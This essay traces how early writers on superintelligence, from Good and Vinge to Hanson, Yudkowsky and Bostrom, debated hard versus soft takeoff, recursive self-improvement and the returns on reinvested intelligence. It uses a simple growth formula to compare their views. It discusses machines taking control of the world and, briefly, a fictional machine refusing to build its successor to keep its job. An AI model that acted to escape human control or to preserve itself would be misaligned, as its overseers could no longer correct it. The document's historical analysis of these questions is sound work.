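# How early writers on superintelligence disagreed about takeoff, safety methods and institutions

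## Who the early writers were and what they shared

A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. Between about 1959 and 2014, a small number of writers argued about what would happen once people built one. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the older worry that machines would take control to 1863, when Samuel Butler predicted that they would come to hold "the real supremacy over the world" and recommended destroying every one of them. In 1951, Alan Turing also expected machines to take control at some stage. The later writers added claims about mechanism and timing that were specific enough to dispute.

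### The people

I. J. Good was a British statistician who worked with Turing on German codes during the Second World War. He wrote about machines designing better machines in 1959, and in 1965 he called the resulting chain an "intelligence explosion". His term for a superintelligence was "ultraintelligent machine". Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote about the subject for general readers in *Mind Children* (1988). Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. He had been speaking about a coming "singularity" since the 1980s, and he wrote an essay about it for a NASA symposium in March 1993. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made his case from charts of past technical progress, in popular books from 1990 onwards.

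Most of the others found each other online in the 1990s. Max More, a philosopher, co-founded the Extropy Institute, an organization for transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human life and ability. Robin Hanson trained in physics and worked on artificial intelligence at Lockheed and NASA, then retrained as an economist and joined George Mason University in 1999. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish computational neuroscientist, later joined the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Its founding director was Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the debate to a wide audience. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* describes the book as growing out of ideas Bostrom had encountered two decades earlier as a young transhumanist.

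Eliezer Yudkowsky, born in 1979, had no formal education after high school. He was arguing with these people as a teenager, and from 2000 he worked on the subject full time at the Singularity Institute. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician turned AI developer, wanted to build a general machine intelligence himself. He was chairman of the AI company Novamente when he reviewed Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments at length (Goertzel 2015). Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wrote *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2002) and argued with Yudkowsky about what goals such machines should have.

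### Where they argued

Good and Bostrom wrote for academic readers, while Moravec and Kurzweil wrote trade books. Much of the debate took place on the Extropians mailing list, which started in 1991. Muehlhauser notes that subscribers agreed to keep the early posts private, so the record of who first proposed what is patchy for those years.

Discussion there tended to wander, and in 1998 Hanson tried to focus it. According to his *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and two weeks of open debate followed on the list in September. Good and Moravec were invited but sent nothing. Hanson, More, Sandberg, Bostrom and Yudkowsky all contributed, so the exchange is the best single record of these five writers' views before any of them was well known. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) later reprinted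 pieces by eight contributors, not including Yudkowsky, in an anthology.

Yudkowsky opened a second list, SL4, in 2000. The name is short for "shock level four", the top level of a scale he had devised for how strange a technological future a person could discuss without alarm. He and Hanson began writing on the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006 and debated takeoff there at length in 2008.

### What the words meant

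Bostrom (1997) defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and most later writers adopted this definition. He counted scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields, and left open whether it ran on a digital computer, a network or cultured brain tissue. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not meet this definition because it could only play chess. A program would meet it by outdoing the best physicists at physics, the best diplomats at negotiation, and the best people in other professions at their own work.

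The Singularity is the expected break in human history when superintelligence arrives. In *The Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected the technical means to create superintelligence within thirty years and wrote that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word in conversation in the 1950s. Vinge borrowed it from mathematics and physics, where it marks a point where a smooth, simple model stops working, and he told his critics in 1998 that he had never meant that anything becomes infinite. Some readers still took it that way and dismissed the idea as unphysical.

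Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, collected nine meanings of "the Singularity" from the literature, several of them from Vinge's essay. One, from an old Extropian FAQ, defines it as the moment when progress stops speeding up and begins to slow down, which is nearly the opposite of what most people meant. In 2014, Bostrom wrote in *Past developments and present capabilities*, the first chapter of *Superintelligence*, that the book is not about the "miscellaneous notions" that people group under the word. AISafety.info reports that AI alignment researchers now seldom use the term.

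"Takeoff", a term still in use, means the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. For example, if a program matched a competent engineer in one year and another outclassed the whole engineering profession ten years later, the takeoff took ten years. Yudkowsky was already comparing takeoff times in 1998. In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, he assigned a long "takeoff time" to brain enhancement because each round needs two steps, in which better technology makes people smarter and those people then develop the next technology, whereas an AI that improves itself needs only one.

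A hard takeoff lasts hours to months, too short for society to respond while it happens. In an example from Vinge's essay, networked machines seem to wake up, and the world is past human control a month or two later, or perhaps a day or two. A soft takeoff lasts years to decades. For example, thinking machines might spread through firms and laboratories over twenty years while courts, markets and parliaments adjusted. Vinge thought a hard takeoff was more likely, but said he hoped for a soft one, which he thought much safer.

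Sandberg distinguished a takeoff's speed from whether it is local (one small group gains the new capability) or global (the whole economy does). A fast takeoff could be global, with the economy doubling every month and no single project in the lead, and a slow one could be local, with one firm gradually pulling ahead of everyone else over thirty years.

### Three schools and three claims

In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then called the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky tried to sort the literature by its arguments. He described three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

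| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can date new inventions fairly precisely | Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make a future different in kind from anything before it | Nobody less intelligent than such a mind can predict what it will do, so the future beyond it is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
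| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence closes a loop | The loop runs away and produces superintelligence before it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky compared the runaway loop to a nuclear chain reaction. The loop keeps growing if each improvement sets off more than one further improvement on average. At an average of 0.9, one improvement leads to about ten in all before the process dies out.

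The schools' core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky pointed out that their strong claims conflict. Suppose someone predicts what computers will be like in 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecast contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, which rules out all such forecasts. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, because minds running at the speed of transistors would not keep to the pace set by human engineers. The event-horizon and explosion schools also contradict each other, since anyone who says that a runaway loop will end in superintelligence at the physical limits is predicting what lies beyond the horizon. A reader who had picked up a bit of each school, a mixture Yudkowsky called "Singularity paste", therefore held beliefs that could not all be true.

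Bostrom had made a similar separation nine years earlier, in his comment on Vinge, and Sandberg credits him with noticing the groupings first. Yudkowsky divided the ideas by why the change happens, but Bostrom divided them by what happens. He distinguished Verticality (technological development becomes extremely fast), Superintelligence (people create minds greater than human) and Unpredictability (nobody can know beforehand what comes after). Vinge seemed to believe all three. Bostrom wanted to know which of them belonged to the definition, and whether there would have been a Singularity if the first two came true and the third failed.

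Bostrom expected superintelligence but was not at all sure that Unpredictability would hold, even if development went vertical. He thought one could say with some confidence that a superintelligence would spread into space at a good fraction of the speed of light. More importantly, people would build it and so could influence its values, which would largely decide what the world became. Someone who knew the builders' values would therefore know something about the outcome, though perhaps not much. A person told that the universe will contain as much pleasure as possible, for example, still has no idea what it will look like. Bostrom also gave a practical reason for resisting Unpredictability. Anyone who really believed it would have no reason to try to make things go well, since they could not tell which present actions would help.

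Writers on the other side usually argued by analogy. Vinge held that superhumans would be as far beyond people as people are beyond goldfish, and the strong event-horizon claim rests on the idea that predicting Deep Blue's next move requires playing chess as well as Deep Blue. But a spectator can guess who will win without being able to guess the next move. Hal Finney, a programmer on the Extropians list, observed that butterflies understand nothing of human society but still predict, well enough for their purposes, that a large animal nearby is dangerous. Hanson objected that goldfish fail to understand people because goldfish cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people can.

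These seem to be good replies to the strong version, and Vinge gave some ground. He kept the intuition but admitted that a more level-headed view like Hanson's now seemed more plausible to him. He reduced his thesis to two points, that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of progress, and that what follows will be harder to understand than past advances were. He now treated verticality as a likely side effect. Hanson, who had organised the exchange hoping to test a definite thesis, concluded in frustration that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans.

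### What they agreed on

None of the eleven thought superintelligence impossible. The opposition came from outsiders such as the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that human understanding involves something no computer can compute. Yudkowsky answered in 1998 that if Penrose was right, engineers could build the machine out of human neurons. Vinge took the chance of failure more seriously than most of his admirers did. When he ranked the possible outcomes that September, he put a very hard takeoff first and, second, a future with no Singularity because programmers never learn to manage really large software.

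Most of the early writers also thought superintelligence might come within decades. In 1965, Good called it more probable than not within the twentieth century. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, made a case for the first third of the twenty-first. Kurzweil settled on 2045 for the Singularity, as Burden (2023) recounts in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. Yudkowsky had T-shirts that read "Singularity 2005", which he described as a target date, not a prediction.

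Hanson was the main dissenter on timing, though he expected uploads (human minds running on computers) within a century or so. In a mailing-list post, *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, he wrote that most people would accept such a transformation over a billion years, but that Vinge was proposing it within a few and had not supplied the analysis to justify the difference. Alexander Chislenko, another of the 1998 commentators, doubted that hardware trends settled anything. He wrote that if programmers can now imitate a small insect, a millionfold gain in memory and speed will give them a lot of very fast insects.

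Good wrote in 1959 that intelligent machines might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. By 1970 he was arguing that even a small chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving early justified discussing it at once, because the repercussions would be enormous. Moravec agreed that intelligent machines threatened human existence, but he wanted to build them quickly anyway, because he thought a virus or an asteroid would sooner or later arrive that only a more capable civilisation could survive.

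The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford disagreed about the scale, expecting a small group to disappear from view while most of humanity barely noticed. Michael Nielsen, also a physicist, thought that superintelligent machines might want things people do not compete for, and live alongside people much as people live alongside bacteria. The astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond the "visionary fringe", a scepticism Burden calls perfectly reasonable for the time.

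The weakest point of consensus was that present choices could affect the result. Good believed this from the start, writing in 1959 that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Moravec agreed in part at most, because he thought a culture that wanted to survive had very little choice about building the machines. Yudkowsky, then eighteen, dissented most clearly in 1998. He granted that people could bring the Singularity forward, or destroy themselves before it came. But he thought a superintelligence would work out for itself what was good, and do so better than its makers could, and that imposing goals on it was a hideously bad idea. He said that if he had to choose between the Singularity and humanity, he would side with the Singularity. Within a few years he had completely reversed his position, and designing a superintelligence's goals became his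 life's work.

By the early 2000s nearly all of them thought that superintelligence was coming and that preparation was worthwhile, but they disagreed about what to prepare for. One dispute was over the speed and concentration of progress. Yudkowsky expected a single program to quickly overtake the rest of the world, while Hanson expected the whole economy to speed up together. Another was over whether safety depended on the machine's goals, on the order in which technologies arrived, or on making people smarter first. The last was over which institutions to rely on. The options included a small dedicated research institute, an open software project, government regulation, and ordinary markets and law.

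## The case for rapid self-improvement

Most writers who expected a hard takeoff relied on the idea that a machine skilled at designing machines can design one better than itself. Good published this idea in two papers six years apart, but he gave a reason to expect rapid improvement only in the earlier one.

### Good's argument

Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, wrote that once someone had designed a good enough machine, perhaps at a cost of $100 million, it could start designing an even better one. An "explosion" would then clearly occur, and machines would take over every problem in science and technology. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, within a factor of one and a half (about 13 to 30 years). This estimate assumed that someone would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not.

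Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the version that nearly everyone has quoted since. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, and he reached the explosion in the very next sentence. With the missing steps filled in, partly from elsewhere in the same paper, the argument runs:

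1. People will build a machine with about the intellectual ability of an ordinary person.
2. Once they can do that, they can build an ultraintelligent machine for not much more money.
3. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine does it better than people do.
4. The machine will actually do this work.
5. Each improved machine can design a further improvement, and the improvements do not shrink so fast that the series stalls.

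Machines therefore leave human intelligence far behind. Premise 3 follows from the definition. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but he gave no argument for premise 5, which most of the later dispute is about.

Good did offer some support for premise 2. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since people could already make human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be a waste of money, but thought it "fairly probable" that one built at double the cost would be ultraintelligent. He did not explain the figure. He expected the machine to be a very large artificial neural network that learned from reward and punishment, so he may have been thinking of something like doubling the network's size.

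On premise 4, Good mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. More raised a milder version of this objection in 1998, suggesting that very fast minds might find other pursuits just as interesting. This looks like a minor obstacle today, since developers decide what their systems work on and have included AI research.

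### Reasons to expect speed

All five premises could hold even if each machine needed fifty years to design the next. Good expected a faster change for a reason unrelated to self-improvement. In 1959 he thought it probable that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to a "critical size". If so, the world would go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore valued attempts to imitate intelligence on ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He seems to have been too pessimistic about less capable machines. People found uses for limited machines, including limited neural networks, long before anything matched a whole human mind.

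In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) based his case for rapid self-improvement on how fast intelligence can solve problems. Animals adapt to new problems about as fast as natural selection can work, because a species can test a new design only by living with it. People can imagine the results of an action before trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines able to run such simulations much faster still would differ from people as much as people differ from the lower animals. He saw no reason why they would not use that speed to create still more intelligent machines, at ever shorter intervals.

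A mind that ran a million times faster than a human one would get through a thousand years of thought in under nine hours. But Vinge doubted that speed was what mattered most. He called a merely fast mind "weakly superhuman" and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight, which presumably it would not. So he needed a further claim, that fast minds would soon discover a better kind of mind, and his comparison with evolution does little to support it.

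Good had started his chain from a machine that already outdid everyone at everything, which Yudkowsky thought was far too demanding. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, he described a seed AI, a program that improves its own design and may begin well below human level ("An acorn is not a tree"). Once each round of improvement made the next easier, he wrote, the whole process could take a fraction of a second. That would leave no time to make new hardware, so all the gain would have to come from better software.

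He gave no calculation for the fraction of a second, and he was less extreme on the Extropians list a little later. He thought that, with computing power equal to a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he could have a machine of superhuman scientific ability running within five years. The Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. He also said he would have put the chance of a Singularity at 5% when Douglas Lenat ran EURISKO, an early-1980s program that revised its own rules of thumb. By 2013 he allowed that takeoff might take anything from seconds to years.

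### What the 1998 critics attacked

Vinge's audiences mostly balked at human-level AI but accepted superintelligence as a small further step. By contrast, More was sure that somebody would eventually build a human-level machine, but doubted the step from there to a superhuman one. He pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence, yet the cognitive scientists among them have not made anyone smarter, and he questioned why machines of the same ability would do better. Running them faster would not help much, he argued, because a research community can already divide a problem among many people, and fast thinkers would still have to carry out experiments and wait for the results. He thought they would need fundamentally better ideas about intelligence.

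An obvious answer is that people cannot directly redesign their own brains. A neuroscientist cannot quickly try out a new cortex, or compare a thousand altered copies of herself and keep the best one. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) later argued that people have compounded the gains from farming, science and computers without ever being able to reinvest them in larger brains or faster neurons. This weakens More's comparison quite a lot, but it does not refute his remark about ideas, since access to one's own code is useful only to a mind that knows what to change.

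More granted that intelligence could build on itself and that a superintelligence should find the next step easier than people find the first one. But he thought enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries, and he expected economic friction to slow their effects further.

Vinge replied to More by making the case for a still more conservative view, in which human-level AI never arrives. He proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", a principle that the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware. Every tenfold gain in computing power would then improve the software by the same fixed amount. Vinge did not claim that this was true, but he suggested how to find out. If programmers went on treating large systems as deterministic engineering, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If they turned to non-deterministic, biological methods, the Singularity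 was probably coming, and in ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems in animal terms. This was a good forecast, since the field switched in the 2010s to training large neural networks instead of programming behaviour line by line, and developers build today's leading systems this way.

Hanson disputed premise 5, that the improvements keep coming, arguing that people usually make the easy improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and eventually another year of schooling adds little. Factory workers keep getting better at their jobs, but more and more slowly. Average IQ scores rose a great deal during the twentieth century, but the rise didn't speed up. Computers made engineers much smarter in effect, yet Moore's law kept to the same pace because the design tasks also became harder. Hanson thought many people instead pictured an engineer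 that makes itself 1% smarter, finds the next 1% exactly as hard as the last, and so reaches infinite intelligence in a finite time.

Hanson also objected to Vinge's argument from speed. He argued that faster-thinking machines would make some kinds of production cheaper, causing a one-time jump in world output, but that nothing about this jump would make output grow faster afterward. He added on the mailing list that economic growth had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that computer processors had become much faster in the twentieth century without much effect on growth.

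Hal Finney answered that computers might still be too small a part of the world's thinking power to have a visible effect, and that this would change within a few decades. Hanson replied that even then he expected a doubling perhaps every two years, which would be astonishing by historical standards but much slower than the month or two in Vinge's essay. Vinge repeated that faster simulation made a very rapid change plausible, but did not defend the timing in more detail.

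Some of Hanson's examples are weak. Learning in schools and factories leaves the brain much the same, so these examples do not show what happens when the gains improve the learner itself. Moore's law is a better test because it involves a feedback loop. Damien Sullivan, another contributor to the 1998 exchange, described how an engineer uses one chip to design a faster chip, which then helps with the next. He agreed that this could produce exponential growth, but he did not see why the growth should be explosive.

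### The dispute as a formula

Sullivan's distinction is easier to see with some algebra. Let I be the intelligence of a machine, measured by how much design work it gets through in a year, and set I at 1 to begin with. Then suppose that

dI/dt = r × I^(2−b)

where r is the yearly rate of improvement at the start, and b says how quickly further improvement gets harder. The 2 in the exponent has a simple origin. A machine of intelligence I does I times as much work, and a given percentage gain is worth more to a machine that is already more intelligent. If b is 0, each further 1% costs the same amount of work for ever. If b is 1, a machine that has become twice as intelligent needs twice as much work for its next 1%, which exactly cancels its advantage.

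This model is only an illustration. Nobody has measured b for machine intelligence, b need not stay constant, and nothing physical becomes infinite. With r at 0.1, so that improvement starts at 10% a year, it gives these results:

| b | I after 10 years | I after 20 years | Kind of growth | Whose assumption it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite | Already infinite | Each doubling takes half as long as the one before | Yudkowsky's Moore's law illustration |
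| 0.5 | 4 | Infinite | Accelerates, more gently at first | Vinge |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | Steady exponential | Sullivan; Hanson on one-off gains in speed |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | The same amount added each year | Hanson on easy improvements running out |

The illustration in the top row comes from an early Yudkowsky essay that Hanson quoted on the list. In it, computers as intelligent as people take two years to double the speed of computers. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, and computing power reaches infinity after four years. In the formula, this is b = 0 with r = 0.25.

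Hanson objected that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the pace of hardware progress, and that nobody would expect twice as many chip researchers to halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky agreed that the scenario was not a plausible forecast and said he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback. He still expected growth to accelerate, because he thought better minds would matter more than faster ones. That puts b below 1, though he never gave a number.

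Vinge's view also implies a b below 1, since he expected each generation of machines to arrive sooner than the last. The 0.5 in the table is only an example. Good's wording is ambiguous. An "explosion" suggests a b below 1, but machines would also leave people far behind at b = 1, given enough time.

Hanson's point about one-off gains corresponds exactly to b = 1, where the growth rate is r regardless of I. A sudden doubling of intelligence then raises its level without changing its growth rate. His examples of slowing improvement suggest that b is above 1. More's doubts are mostly about r. If human-level machines improve themselves by only 0.1% a year at first, intelligence takes a thousand years to run away even when b = 0.

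A large r can also produce a hard takeoff without any acceleration. At b = 1, a machine that doubles its intelligence every hour becomes about a thousand times more intelligent in ten hours. Anyone who wants to rule out a hard takeoff therefore has to address both r and b.

### Returns on reinvested thought

In 2013 Yudkowsky returned to the problem in economic terms, asking how much extra thinking a mind gets back when it invests its thinking in improving itself.

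In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* he added figures to his nuclear comparison, using the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 further neutrons, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had produced the same multiplication alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on how long each return takes to arrive as well as on its size.

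Building a chip factory would take an AI years, but rewriting its code or renting more computers may take hours or less. Yudkowsky noted that an AI would much prefer an investment that grows by 0.1% an hour to one that returns a hundredfold after a year. With constant reinvestment, the hourly one grows more than six-thousandfold in a year.

He sketched three outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", each gain of the same size requires many times more thought than the one before, so even millions of machines as able as the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one. In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, a view he attributed roughly to Hanson. In an "intelligence explosion", a single system improves itself quickly and keeps going. He compared this to a nuclear reactor in which each prompt neutron leads to well over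 one more.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for an explosion was human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so the returns on improving brains do not seem to have fallen steeply. Natural selection achieved this although it is very slow and has no foresight. In a population of a hundred thousand, a mutation with a 3% advantage needs about 768 generations to spread to everyone, whereas a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of working parts in a day. Natural selection also applied steady pressure, while a mind that improved itself would apply more as it got smarter. Yudkowsky argued that such a mind would either get stuck early or improve explosively fast, with only a narrow range in between.

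Under the formula, this conclusion seems too strong for the evidence. Yudkowsky read the fossil record as showing that intelligence rose in proportion to the total effort of selection, or somewhat faster. If it rose in exact proportion, putting the mind in charge of the effort gives b = 1, which is steady exponential growth. If it rose with the square of the effort, b = 0.5 and growth runs away. His reading covers both cases. He also admitted that his summary of the record was "incredibly oversimplified", and that selection for intelligence had probably grown stronger over time, which would hide some diminishing returns.

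He also listed evidence that pointed the other way, without favouring either side. The total number of scientific papers grows exponentially, but he doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He proposed looking for a causal explanation that fits all such facts at once, instead of arguing over which historical curve AI most resembles.

In 2001, Yudkowsky asked Kurzweil why his chart showed Moore's law continuing at the same pace after computers were a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil suggested that the work might get harder at exactly the rate that the machines got smarter, which corresponds to b = 1 in the formula. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match.

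In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) had already identified the premise on which the argument most depends. His "proportionality thesis" holds that an increase in a system's intelligence produces a matching increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If the thesis fails, so that a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5% and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above where it began. Even if the thesis is true, the speed of improvement also depends on how long each generation of machines takes to design the next. The thesis gives b = 1 if every generation takes equally long, and b = 0 if a machine twice as intelligent does the work in half the time.

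Chalmers also separated the ability to design minds from the other abilities people call intelligence. A machine might keep getting better at designing minds without improving much at diplomacy or medicine. Good did not have to consider this possibility, because he had defined his machine as better than any human at every intellectual activity.

David Thorstad, also a philosopher, argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that nobody had given good enough reasons to expect such growth to last. He thought good ideas become harder to find, a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and growth eventually reaches physical limits. He cited, for example, an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

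This example supports Thorstad's case less than it seems to. Chip density doubled about every two years, so over roughly four decades it rose about a millionfold. If an eighteenfold increase in effort keeps percentage growth steady through a millionfold improvement, b is about 0.2, which is well below 1 and so in the explosive range. Yudkowsky had made a similar point about Intel, whose chips improved faster than its research spending grew.

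However, the figure of 0.2 describes transistors, while the formula is about the ability to do design work. If that ability rises only slowly with computing power, b is higher. It exceeds 1 if a thousandfold increase in computing power makes a mind less than four times as good at design. Thorstad has better evidence on this point, since exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in chess and weather forecasting. This pattern is much like the principle Vinge had invented for the sake of argument.

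The chess case has two problems. First, chess ratings are a kind of logarithmic scale, on which a fixed gap in points means a fixed chance of winning, so steady gains in points are larger than they sound. Second, chess programs can improve through better software as well as better hardware. Yudkowsky compared Deep Blue, rated at around 2,700, with a later program, Deep Rybka 3, which reached 3,202 on about a fifth of the computing power. A seed AI would look for software improvements like these, and Thorstad's evidence about hardware does not show how quickly they run out.

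### What would settle the value of b

In 1998 nobody had a machine that could do AI research, so both sides had to guess at b from other kinds of progress. Estimating b would require comparing records of how much of the research machines do and how fast the resulting systems improve. If the time between equal gains got shorter as machines took over more of the work, with money, staff and computing power held constant, that would suggest b is below 1.

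The first record would not be enough by itself, because it would measure the share of the work done by machines rather than the rate of progress. If machines did a quarter of a laboratory's research instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about a third faster, which is compatible with any value of b.

The second record is also easy to misread. If machines improved themselves without help and their ability doubled at regular intervals, b would be about 1. But if people were still supervising the research and adding money and chips, the extra resources could keep progress steady even as each improvement got harder, and the true b could be well above 1.

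More's doubt calls for a different test, one that checks whether a machine can find better ideas about intelligence and not just complete experiments faster. A poor result would suggest a low r for that machine. It would be much weaker evidence about b, which depends on how the task changes as the machines improve.

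## The case for a slower takeoff

Someone could accept the whole argument for self-improvement and still expect a slow takeoff, if something other than intelligence limited the speed of progress. Kurzweil tied that speed to the price of computing, Hibbard to the time a mind needs to learn judgement, and More to firms, money and building work. Hanson reasoned from past rates of economic growth rather than from the technology.

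Vinge wanted a soft takeoff but didn't expect one. According to LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff*, Moravec and Kurzweil also preferred a soft takeoff because it would be safer and easier to engineer. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that people can correct some mistakes during a slow takeoff, whereas in a sudden one they can rely only on theory they prepared beforehand.

### Kurzweil's curves

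Kurzweil charts past progress, such as how much computing $1,000 buys, and extends the curve. He expects $1,000 to buy a human brain's worth of computing and, about a decade later, a thousand brains' worth, or roughly one doubling a year. Goertzel (2015) notes in *Superintelligence* that Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, so Kurzweil's takeoff lasts about sixteen years.

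Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), nineteen years after *The Singularity Is Near*. In the later book, he expects people to begin connecting their brains to computers through microscopic devices in the 2030s, and to have multiplied their intelligence a millionfold by 2045. In his account, machines never leave humanity behind, because people use the same technology to improve themselves.

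Yudkowsky (2002), in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, was baffled by Kurzweil's timing. He had heard Kurzweil predict superhuman AI for 2029 and then add that the Singularity would not start to "tear the fabric of human understanding until 2040". On another occasion, Kurzweil told him that AIs thinking a million times faster than people were another reason to expect Moore's law to stay on course. Yudkowsky concluded that Kurzweil used "Singularity" to mean ordinary technological progress, which produces superintelligence and then continues at the same pace. Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, similarly thought Kurzweil sometimes imagined a world much like the present one, with better gadgets, AIs to talk to, and no disease or poverty.

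Kurzweil's remark about Moore's law makes sense if progress would have fallen behind schedule without the AIs' help. A chart of computing prices can't show whether it would have, because it tracks only the pace of progress, not the effort behind it.

Chislenko had a more basic doubt about extrapolating from trends. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, he remarked that people always watch whichever quantity is about to peak. They had charted population until its growth slowed, and then energy use until that slowed too. They moved on to expansion into space, but turned to computer memory and speed before it slowed. He recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would reach the size of a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Vinge agreed that people had this habit, but thought computing power deserved special attention because of its plausible connection with superhuman intelligence.

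Kurzweil's defence is that a long exponential curve consists of many S-shaped ones, with a new technology taking over as the previous one levels off. This fits the history of computing quite well, although nothing guarantees that the next technology will be ready in time. In 1998, Sandberg considered what would happen if chips stopped shrinking in 2020 and the replacement was ten years late. He thought the industry would either relax and write more efficient software or turn to large numbers of processors working in parallel. AI developers did turn to parallel processors, but before chips had stopped improving.

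### Moravec's robots

Moravec also began with computing power, but he measured progress by comparing machines with animals. In *Robot* (1999) he described four generations of general-purpose robots, about a decade apart. The first, around 2010, would have roughly the mental ability of a lizard. The second, around 2020, would be mouse-like and learn from experience. The third would be monkey-like and able to imagine the results of its actions, and the fourth, by about 2040, would reason as well as people. Robots would later run the economy and spread into space. Vinge described this as a soft takeoff in which old-style humans keep the Earth while ruthless competition goes on elsewhere.

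In Moravec's account, the succession takes decades because robots repeat the evolution of animals, though much faster, and reasoning comes last. Language models broke that order by writing essays and computer code before any robot could reliably tidy an unfamiliar house. His estimate may still be reasonable for how long machines need to take over physical work, but it is a poor guide to when they will surpass people at research, which is what a takeoff mainly depends on.

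### Hibbard on learning from experience

In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) expected "years or even decades" to pass between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, partly because difficult technical problems would probably keep turning up after the first success. (SIAI was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.) He thought the first intelligent machines might themselves be decades away.

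Hibbard's more distinctive reason was that using intelligence well requires many fine value judgements, which a mind can learn to make only from experience. People take decades to mature. A superintelligent machine might learn faster, but he thought it might also need much more experience, just as higher animals generally take longer to grow up than lower ones.

The comparison with animals leaves out copying. Every child has to learn from the beginning, but a developer can copy a trained machine in minutes and run many copies at once. A thousand copies could gather twenty years of experience in about a week, if they can pool what they learn.

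Some experience cannot be hurried in this way. To find out how a new way of teaching six-year-olds affects them at thirty, a machine has to wait 24 years or make do with records of similar cases. Hibbard's argument is therefore quite strong for politics and education, where mistakes take years to show. It is weaker for programming, where a test may take seconds, and improving an AI's software is mostly programming.

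Hibbard also thought that current research was making no real progress on the "grounding problem" of connecting words to sensory experience. In his example, a machine cannot reason intelligently about horses unless it connects the word with the sight, sound, smell and touch of horses. Language models have since learned to answer difficult questions about horses mostly from text, so grounding seems to have been less of an obstacle than he believed.

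### More's "Surge"

More had already questioned whether superintelligence would follow quickly from human-level AI. In the second half of his 1998 comment, he supposed that it did appear suddenly and argued that its effects would still be gradual, "a Surge, not a Singularity". To change the world, a superintelligence would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines. Physical changes would also take time, unless advanced robotics and nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) already existed. The superintelligence would slightly speed up the organisations it dealt with, but would mostly have to work at their pace.

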